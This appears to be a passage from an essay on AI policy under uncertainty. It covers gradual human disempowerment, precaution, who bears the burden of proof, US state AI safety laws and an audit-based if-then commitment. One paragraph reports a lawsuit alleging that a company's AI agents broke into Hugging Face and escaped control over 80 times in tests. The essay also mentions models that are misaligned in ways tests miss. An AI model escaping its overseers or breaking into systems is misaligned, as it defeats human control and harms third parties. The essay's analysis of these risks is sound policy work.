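Still, officials can change the chance of lock-in. If the harm were certain to be irreversible and p were 10 per cent, acting now would have the lower expected loss as long as the restriction had less than a one-in-six chance of becoming permanent. A restriction that expires unless the legislature renews it might meet that condition. An agency with its own staff, budget and power to decide who may build AI might not, and it could also raise q by concentrating control of AI in a few hands.

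### What would make disempowerment irreversible

Sienicki and Sienicki define permanent disempowerment as the loss of meaningful human influence over civilisation's long-term course, together with the permanent lack of any realistic way to restore it. A society that hasn't recovered after fifty years may still recover later, so they want an explanation of why recovery would remain out of reach. They also distinguish a forecast from an outcome, since experts' belief that recovery is unlikely is evidence about q but doesn't show that the loss is irreversible.

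People can take decisions back from AI only if they want to, somebody has the power to order it, and enough people or replaceable systems can do the work. A ministry whose staff have forgotten how to assess welfare claims has lost only the ability to do the work, and it could probably train new staff within a few years, perhaps with help from AI. If the public relies on AI-written news that rarely mentions the problem, people may not want a change. Recovery is hardest when a government keeps power with automated police and soldiers and doesn't need its citizens' taxes, because its people might know what they had lost and still have no way to make the government give it back.

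The best reason to expect irreversibility is that people would no longer have the tools they used to reverse earlier losses. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to seize power, but elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. A government with an automated army wouldn't face that refusal. Dictatorships have also fallen apart when the dictator died, but a state could keep copying and replacing its AI systems indefinitely.

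The Soviet Union also gives reason for doubt, because it looked permanent to many well-informed people until shortly before it ended. People would have to lose influence in nearly every country, including those that had watched it happen elsewhere. Some people would presumably still own or command many of the AI systems, and they might quarrel with each other and seek public support. If they didn't, a small group would rule everyone else, which would be terrible but wouldn't quite be humanity's loss of control over its future. Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that any assessment requires a judgement about whose influence counts.

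It is also hard to show that a loss would be permanent. If a disempowered society had a 10 per cent chance of recovering in each decade, it would have a 65 per cent chance of recovering within a century and 96 per cent within three. For the loss to be permanent, the chance of recovery has to keep falling towards zero. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons why it might fall, but they don't show that it would fall that far.

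However, a government doesn't need to settle whether the loss would last forever. If people lost their influence for a century, almost everyone alive at the start would die before it returned, and that might well justify the 100 in the example. If q includes losses that long, it could be substantial even if permanent disempowerment is unlikely. This worry remains even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that slow harms are unlikely to be existential, because a harm can last a lifetime without being existential.

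### Weak and strong precaution

People who want governments to act before the evidence is conclusive often appeal to the precautionary principle, but some versions of it forbid very little and others almost everything. A weak version appears in Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. It says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage.

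*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that precaution has become a general principle of international law and obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. The paper acknowledges that lawyers still debate the principle's exact legal content. Its argument also relies on the right to life, so it would need a different basis to cover people who lose political influence but still live comfortably.

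The weak version rules out only the argument that a government should do nothing because it isn't certain. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this version. The government would still have to decide whether a given measure was cost-effective, which depends on p, q and the chance of lock-in.

A strong version of the precautionary principle forbids any activity that might cause serious harm until somebody shows it is safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that this would forbid every option, including the precautions themselves. The principle would forbid deploying AI if it might slowly disempower people, but it would also forbid banning AI, because a ban might delay a treatment for cancer or give the government dangerous new powers. Sunstein thinks people miss the contradiction because they notice some risks and overlook others.

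This objection is decisive against a principle that counts any imaginable harm, but philosophers have proposed narrower principles. Stephen Gardiner, drawing on John Rawls, argues in a 2006 paper that it is reasonable to choose the option with the least bad worst case when decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, care fairly little about what they could gain beyond that worst case, and couldn't accept some possible outcomes of the other options. Gardiner adds that the threats have to be realistic.

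Gradual disempowerment meets two of Gardiner's conditions for precaution, since nobody has reliable probabilities for it and most people would find it unacceptable. But the conditions also require that people care little about what the precaution makes them give up. A general ban on AI doesn't meet this requirement, because it could prevent cures for serious diseases, which most people care about. A rule that each ministry keep enough trained people to do its work without AI does meet it, because the country would give up only some savings and, at worst, would pay staff it didn't need.

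Daniel Steel, another philosopher, replies to Sunstein that precautions must be judged consistently. The standard of evidence used to justify a precaution must not also rule it out because of the harms it might cause. A licensing regime justified only by the possibility that humans lose influence would probably fail this test, because the regime might also become a permanent and abusive government power. Its defenders would need stronger evidence for the loss of influence than there is for the abuse of power. The staffing rule would pass easily, since it is hard to describe a realistic catastrophe that it might cause. If two precautions pass, Steel says governments should choose the less costly one.

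### Deciding without the probabilities

The obvious objection to the worked example is that nobody knows p or q. Narayanan and Kapoor reject probability estimates for AI risk, and they add that it is uncertain whether each policy, including doing nothing, would help or harm, and by how much. We therefore can't use the table to determine which policy is right.

The calculation can still expose a bad argument. People who decide the question on a small p alone are assuming something about q, while those who rely only on irreversibility are assuming that the restriction can be undone. The calculation also shows for which measures the case depends least on the unknown numbers.

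Suppose the staffing rule costs 0.5, can be repealed at any time, and would prevent a quarter of the harm. It would be worth adopting if p exceeded 12.5 per cent when q is 0, or 2 per cent when q is 1. If the trained staff also saved the ministry 0.5 by keeping it open during computer failures and cyberattacks, the rule would cost nothing on balance, and nobody would need to estimate p. Narayanan and Kapoor call such policies robust.

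Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions whose mistakes they can find quickly and fix easily. A ministry could automate one office at a time, buy AI from several suppliers and keep its old procedures in working order. The same advice applies to restrictions, which could be narrow and have an expiry date. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes that regulators either release a system immediately or test it in a controlled setting and then release or withdraw it. This approach would suit a faulty medical chatbot better than a slow loss of human influence, which might not show up in any single trial.

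Reversible steps can also add up to something that people can't reverse. Genus and Stirling note that incremental changes may have large cumulative effects. Each of a government's fifty offices might be able to go back to human decisions by borrowing experienced staff from the others, but if all fifty automated, there would be nobody left to borrow. Officials would have to test whether the whole government could still manage without AI, for instance by running several offices without it for a week each year. If those offices completed less of their work during the test week every year, officials would have good reason to think that q was rising, even if they didn't know its value.

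## Who should have to prove what before a policy is adopted

If the offices that ran without AI for a week each year kept getting slower, somebody would still have to decide whether that was reason enough to stop automating. The ministry might say that the slowdown was slight and the savings large, and its critics might say the reverse. If the data didn't settle the dispute, the decision would depend on which side had the burden of proof.

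### Three rules

Suppose that 1,000 banks, insurers and public agencies each make 0.1 per cent of a country's important decisions. Suppose also that once AI makes more than 60 per cent of those decisions, people can no longer correct the institutions that affect their lives, and that nobody knows this limit beforehand.

One possible rule requires a regulator to show harm before restricting anything. This protects people from officials who are mistaken or want more power, and it would have prevented the controls on encryption. A regulator who has seen a harm also knows what form it takes and can write a narrower law. But in this country no single organisation causes the loss, because taking AI away from any one of them would change the total by only a tenth of a percentage point. A regulator who had to prove that a particular bank had caused the loss would lose every case, even after the country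 had passed the limit. The regulator could instead try to prove that automation as a whole was harmful, but the proof might come too late to use.

Under the opposite rule, which governments apply to new medicines, the developer must show that its product is safe. The developer knows the product best and profits from it, so it seems fair for it to pay for the research, and it has a strong reason to do that research if it can't sell anything until it has finished. But a drug trial compares patients who take the drug with patients who don't, and nobody can run a similar trial on a country. No developer could prove that its model won't contribute to a loss of influence 20 years later through decisions that its customers haven't made yet. If regulators took the requirement literally, nobody could release anything. If they let each organisation show that its own contribution was negligible, all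 1,000 would pass and the country would still exceed the limit.

A third rule requires stronger evidence for measures that are more costly and harder to reverse. Kapoor and Narayanan's test for extraordinary interventions roughly follows this rule. The rule lets a government act on weak evidence when a mistake would do little damage, and it doesn't require anyone to trace the harm to a particular company. Its weakness is that it usually applies only to restrictions. In the decision example, the case for acting also depended on whether people could undo the harm. A government that examines only its own restrictions will treat automation as if it had no costs and could be reversed.

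The obvious fix is to apply the same scale to delegation, at least when the state is delegating. An agency that wanted AI to decide welfare claims would first have to show that it could go back to making the decisions itself. A single organisation can prove this, for instance by deciding a few hundred claims without AI, whereas it can't prove the absence of a society-wide harm. The requirement would be harder to justify for private firms, which don't owe the public the same reasons a government does. As with the fifty government offices, someone would also have to test several organisations at once.

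### How a demand for evidence can prevent the evidence

Casper and colleagues argue that a high standard of evidence can prevent people from gathering the evidence it requires. AI companies hold much of that evidence, so if legislators reject a disclosure law because nobody has demonstrated the harm, they also reject the means of finding out whether the harm exists.

Companies may even have a reason not to look for risks. Casper and colleagues quote a legal website's warning that an engineer's email about a possible design fault could later help an opposing lawyer win a case. A company that must document its risks can't protect itself by keeping quiet about them.

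A recent lawsuit shows how much voluntary disclosure may leave out. In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI over an incident in which its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The complaint alleges that the company admitted to state investigators that its agents had slipped out of its control over 80 times in tests, though it had told the public about only 27 of these incidents (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). A company spokesperson replied that the lawsuit singled out OpenAI for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The court hasn't ruled on the allegations, but if the numbers are right, OpenAI had publicly disclosed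 at most about a third of the incidents.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with AI systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they say it is a reason to go ahead with a process rule.

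They propose 15 goals for such rules:

- Governments would set up institutes to study AI risks and would require developers to register their most advanced systems.
- Developers would document each system's intended uses and scale, their own risk assessment and an independent one, and their plans for reducing risks to society. They would also report on how people use the system after release, on security, on computing resources, and on procedures for shutting the system down.
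- The public would see redacted versions of these documents and regulators would see all of them. Courts could compare a defendant's documents with those of similar companies.
- Labels would identify content made by AI, the law would protect whistleblowers, and developers would have to report serious incidents promptly.

Critics might say that this paperwork would burden developers. Casper and colleagues answer that several large companies have already promised to do the most demanding parts. Others might call it a slippery slope, since the information could lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded policymakers. That is a good reply if officials read the evidence fairly, but people who fear a permanent expansion of government powers doubt that they will. The distinction between process and substance can also be unclear. If a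 developer can't release a product until an outside assessment is finished, a six-month assessment delays the product about as much as a licence does.

The larger gap for slow risks is that almost every goal concerns the developers of advanced systems. Reports on use after release would help, but a ministry that buys a model isn't its developer, so it wouldn't have to report anything. A sixteenth goal could require organisations that use AI for important decisions to record which decisions they have handed over to it and which they have taken back.

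### Tobacco, fossil fuels and motives

Casper and colleagues also ask readers to guess who said what in three unlabelled quotations, which are hard to tell apart. In 1965, a cancer doctor told Congress to do nothing about tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990, the physicist Fred Singer called the science of climate change "too uncertain to justify drastic action". The third quotation comes from a 2024 letter in which members of Congress urged Newsom to reject SB 1047. S. J. Green, who ran research at British American Tobacco while it was playing down the dangers of smoking, later said a demand for scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay".

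*AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) compares people who dismiss AI's risks with climate-change deniers, and says that researchers whose careers depend on AI can't judge its dangers impartially. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) makes a similar case but admits that the analogy has limits, because some leaders of AI companies talk about the risks themselves. One cynical explanation is that they want regulators to depend on them for advice.

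The history is a good reason to be suspicious when a company asks for more evidence, but it isn't a reason to believe that the harm is real, because a company that would lose money from a rule will ask for more evidence whether or not its product is dangerous. Tobacco and fossil fuels are also famous examples because the harm turned out to be real. In the four false alarms that Hansen and Tickner confirmed, anyone who had asked for more evidence would have been right.

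A useful test for people who want more evidence is whether they would support rules that produce it. An article in the AI newsletter Transformer, written during the debate over SB 1047, suggests a related test of whether they will say in advance what evidence would change their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor clearly pass the first test, since they want disclosure and incident reporting. They do less well on the second, because they have said what evidence would count against their view of AI but not how much of it would justify a particular restriction.

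Casper and colleagues aim some of this criticism at a 2024 article on evidence-based AI policy that Narayanan co-wrote. They complain that five of its 17 authors had undisclosed links to companies that regulation might affect, and that its four research milestones were easy to agree with but "unworkably vague". The article later carried a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, which it did not identify.

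### The reply in Science

In July 2025 Narayanan and 19 co-authors, many from the same group, returned to the subject in the journal Science, this time listing several authors' industry positions in the acknowledgements. They concede that people have used evidence-based policy as an excuse for inaction. They cite tobacco companies that exploited inconclusive studies and fossil-fuel companies that misled the public despite their internal forecasts of severe harm.

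Narayanan and co-authors also observe that fields disagree about what counts as evidence. In health policy it generally means randomised trials or observational data, while economic policy also accepts theoretical work such as macroeconomic forecasts. The difference matters for slow risks because a drug regulator would have no use for Restrepo's model of wages after automation, but a finance ministry might treat it as ordinary evidence. Narayanan and co-authors don't say which standard AI policy should follow. If it follows economics, policymakers can't dismiss structural theorists' arguments merely because they are theoretical. However, a finance ministry can soon compare its forecasts with what happened, and nobody can yet do that for gradual disempowerment.

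Their recommendations overlap heavily with the 15 goals. They want policymakers to encourage testing before release, require large companies to disclose more about safety, monitor harm after release, and protect outside researchers from legal action. They say companies are least open about how people use their models after release. They also say disclosure should usually reach the public as well as governments, because journalists, academics and citizens are often the first to identify harm.

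The two papers differ more over what should happen next. The 2024 article says evidence of the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy". Casper and colleagues don't think thin evidence should always block a strong rule. They also defend using computing power to decide which developers a process rule covers, because a mistake would lead, at worst, to some unnecessary paperwork. The Science article warns against relying entirely on that measure.

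The *Science* paper recommends focusing on marginal risk, the risk AI adds to that of existing technologies. This works well for a chatbot that gives dangerous advice, because researchers can compare it with a search engine. But it could hide a slow harm, because each new system might add very little to existing automation while the total could still grow large.

Suppose a government adopted every measure that both papers support, and after five years the evidence about slow harm was still inconclusive. Those who want a high standard of evidence for strong rules would presumably not restrict automation. Structural theorists would reply that five years of delegation had made the harm harder to reverse. Disclosure can narrow this disagreement but may not end it, so someone still has to bear the burden of proof.

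The *Science* paper recommends preparing for such disagreements with if-then protocols, which set out in advance which evidence will trigger which response. It points out that governments already do this in fiscal, climate and disaster policy. People who disagree about when the evidence will appear can still work together on the response.

### From disclosure to bans

Neither side has published a list of what evidence it would want for each kind of measure, but their writings suggest one.

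| Measure | What normal-technology authors would probably want | What structural theorists would probably want |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | A reason to think the information would be useful | The same, with information from organisations that use AI |
| Independent audits | Competent auditors and a reasonable cost | Auditors who examine how organisations use AI as well as the models |
| Resilience spending | Benefits under several different forecasts | Evidence that people could still do the work themselves |
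| Limits on delegating public decisions | For critical systems, no demonstrated harm; for routine decisions, errors that better oversight hasn't fixed | Signs that staff are losing the ability to overrule AI |
| Licensing of models | A severe harm that resilience can't handle, and firm limits on officials' powers | Evidence that it would protect human influence without concentrating power |
| A broad ban | Very strong evidence of catastrophe and no workable alternative | Signs that a lasting loss is close, and that rival countries would join |

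Neither side requires proof of harm before supporting disclosure or audits. In the November 2025 statement in Asterisk, Narayanan, Kapoor and three of the *AI 2027* authors say that developers of the most advanced AI should have to be open about their safety measures, and that independent auditors should evaluate systems during and after training. They also want stronger whistleblower protections, legal safe harbours for independent researchers, and more technical expertise in government. They say rapid AI progress in secret would be dangerous, so the public should learn quickly about capabilities and safety incidents.

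The signatories' rule against autonomous AI control of critical systems covers "government decision making processes" as well as nuclear weapons and data centres. As signatories, Narayanan and Kapoor already accept a precautionary limit on handing public decisions to AI, which is close to what structural theorists want.

*AI 2027* opposes giving autonomous AI systems control over important decisions because today's systems may be misaligned, often in ways that tests miss. In a footnote, it says that handing over such decisions may make sense once somebody has rigorously shown that the AI is aligned or adequately controlled. Kulveit and colleagues think the danger could become serious at that point, because a government would then have a good reason to delegate almost everything. Restricting only "autonomous" systems also leaves a large gap, since an official who approves 300 recommendations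 an hour without reading them is still formally in control.

The statement also says that the spread of AI through the economy is generally good, partly because people learn about its risks by using it. A structural theorist could agree that people learn this way and still want some offices to keep working without AI.

Licensing divides people differently. In their reply to Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of strong measures where they would stop, for instance whether they would also require approval for each new model or restrict the movement of researchers. If supporters can't name a limit, Kapoor and Narayanan expect their demands to keep growing. The request is fair, and structural theorists have reason to make it too, because they also fear concentrated power.

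A measure's name is a poor guide to how strong the evidence for it should be. A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons would have almost no downside, while a badly written disclosure law could ruin small companies. Each measure in the table is assumed to be broad enough to matter but no broader than necessary.

In the same 2026 reply, Kapoor and Narayanan complain that the federal government had taken no concrete action even on transparency, audits and safe harbours, which they and their opponents support. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a House draft that would override state AI laws for three years. By September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let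 Washington block unsafe models* (2026). If either draft became law without reporting requirements equivalent to those it overrode, the country could lose some of the evidence that is easiest to obtain.

### What the state laws would notice

California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. SB 53 requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks, and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are similar but allow only 72 hours for most reports.

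Illinois also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Supporters wanted audits in California and New York too, but the requirement was dropped from both laws, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

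These are mostly process rules. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* concludes that regulators care less about dictating how companies achieve safety than about making them show they have considered the risks. Legislators in three states have therefore accepted the argument that such rules need less proof.

None of the three laws would cover a gradual loss of human influence. *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models)* (AGORA, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in "a single incident". The incident must also involve expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety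 and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same definition. A gradual loss of influence involves no single incident, need not injure anyone, and could happen while every model follows its instructions.

The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so a federal department that legally handed all its decisions to AI would fall outside it. Because the main duties apply to developers, a bank or a state ministry that merely uses AI has nothing to report. The auditors in Illinois won't fill this gap, because their job is to check whether a developer has complied with the rules on frameworks and disclosure.

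Legislators narrowed SB 53 further before passing it, limiting some categories of critical safety incident to those that "actually result in harm", according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Under the final law, a loss of control counts as an incident in its own right only if it causes death or bodily injury. The attack on Hugging Face apparently injured nobody, and the attorney general's case, as Xinhua describes it, relies on the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance.

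Public nuisance could be a basis for a case about slow harm, because it covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. But the state still needs a defendant, and in the country with 1,000 organisations, each could truthfully blame the other 999. New York's law expressly allows developers to argue that another person or factor was responsible. That is fair in an ordinary case, but in a case about slow harm, developers could nearly always make this argument.

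Small changes would improve these laws. New York's oversight office, from 2028, and the Illinois agency, from 2029, must publish yearly reports, which can recommend changes to the law, but California's yearly review covers only which models and developers its law applies to. Any of these states could ask large developers for an annual summary of how customers use their models for consequential decisions, and whether the AI advises or decides. Anthropic already publishes statistics on how people use its models, so the request is practical. The summary would show where to check whether people had lost influence, though it wouldn't answer that question.

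### An if-then commitment for slow harm

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a specified action if a specified thing is observed. The writer Holden Karnofsky and others developed the idea for AI models. For example, if a model could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons, its developer would have to make sure that even a determined user couldn't get that advice from it. The article in Transformer recommends the approach because no restriction takes effect until the evidence appears, and people who doubt it will appear lose very little by agreeing.

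Most of these commitments depend on what a model can do, so a slow loss of human influence wouldn't trigger them. Every model could pass every test while ministry staff forgot how to work without AI. To cover that risk, the commitments would need to depend on changes in the organisations that use the models.

A legislature could write one for a ministry that uses AI to decide welfare claims:

- **Indicator:** Twice a year, an outside auditor secretly plants 400 wrong AI decisions among the real ones and counts how many the staff find and reverse. The auditor withdraws any that they miss before a claimant is affected.
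- **Threshold:** The staff catch fewer than 80 per cent in two consecutive tests.
- **Action:** The ministry stops automating further decisions and retrains its staff. If the result is still below 80 per cent a year later, people take back a fifth of the automated claims.
- **Expiry:** The rule lapses after five years unless the legislature renews it.

The numbers are only illustrative, but a test of this size would be fairly reliable. If the staff could really catch 84 per cent of errors, two bad results in a row would occur in fewer than one in 1,000 pairs of tests. If they could catch only 76 per cent, the rule would take effect more than nine times out of ten.

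The commitment would also take effect much sooner than an ordinary law. In the earlier example, the share of AI decisions that staff could overrule started at 90 per cent and fell by 3 points a year, and a new law took effect after nine years, when the share was 63 per cent. If the share of planted errors that staff caught followed the same path, the commitment would most likely take effect within four and a half years, when staff still caught at least 76 per cent. If the share fell by 10 points a year, the commitment would take effect within two years, at 70 per cent or more, while the ordinary law would take effect after seven years, at 20 per cent. Most of the time saved comes from passing the law first and not having to prove what caused the decline.

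The ministry could cheat in several ways. Managers might put their best people on duty if they knew when a test was coming, so the auditor should choose the dates and keep them secret. Staff might learn to recognise planted errors without getting better at finding real ones. The auditor could make this harder by planting copies of mistakes found through successful appeals, and by checking whether claimants were winning more appeals while the test results stayed good. Staff could also look independent by reversing every decision, so the auditor should count how many correct decisions they overturn.

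The ministry could also evade the rule more subtly, by calling the AI's output a recommendation and having an official approve it so that the decision no longer counts as automated. The rule should therefore cover every claim in which the official sees the AI's answer before reaching their own.

The biggest weakness is that the government could repeal the rule just before it took effect. The Transformer article warns that companies will ignore voluntary commitments under competitive pressure, and a government short of money might do the same. A statute that let claimants' groups go to court would make this harder. Structural theorists would still object that the rule relies on the legislature and the courts, which might be losing influence too. That is a reason to set the threshold while those institutions are strong, and high enough that action begins early.

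Even an honest result would measure only the ministry's ability to do its work, not whether the government still listened to voters. A second commitment could be tied to the share of government revenue that comes from AI companies. Choosing what action it should trigger would be the hard part, because cutting the tax would also take money from people who had lost their wages. With the oil states in mind, a legislature might promise that above some threshold, part of the money would go directly to citizens rather than through the government's budget, though a later government could break the promise.
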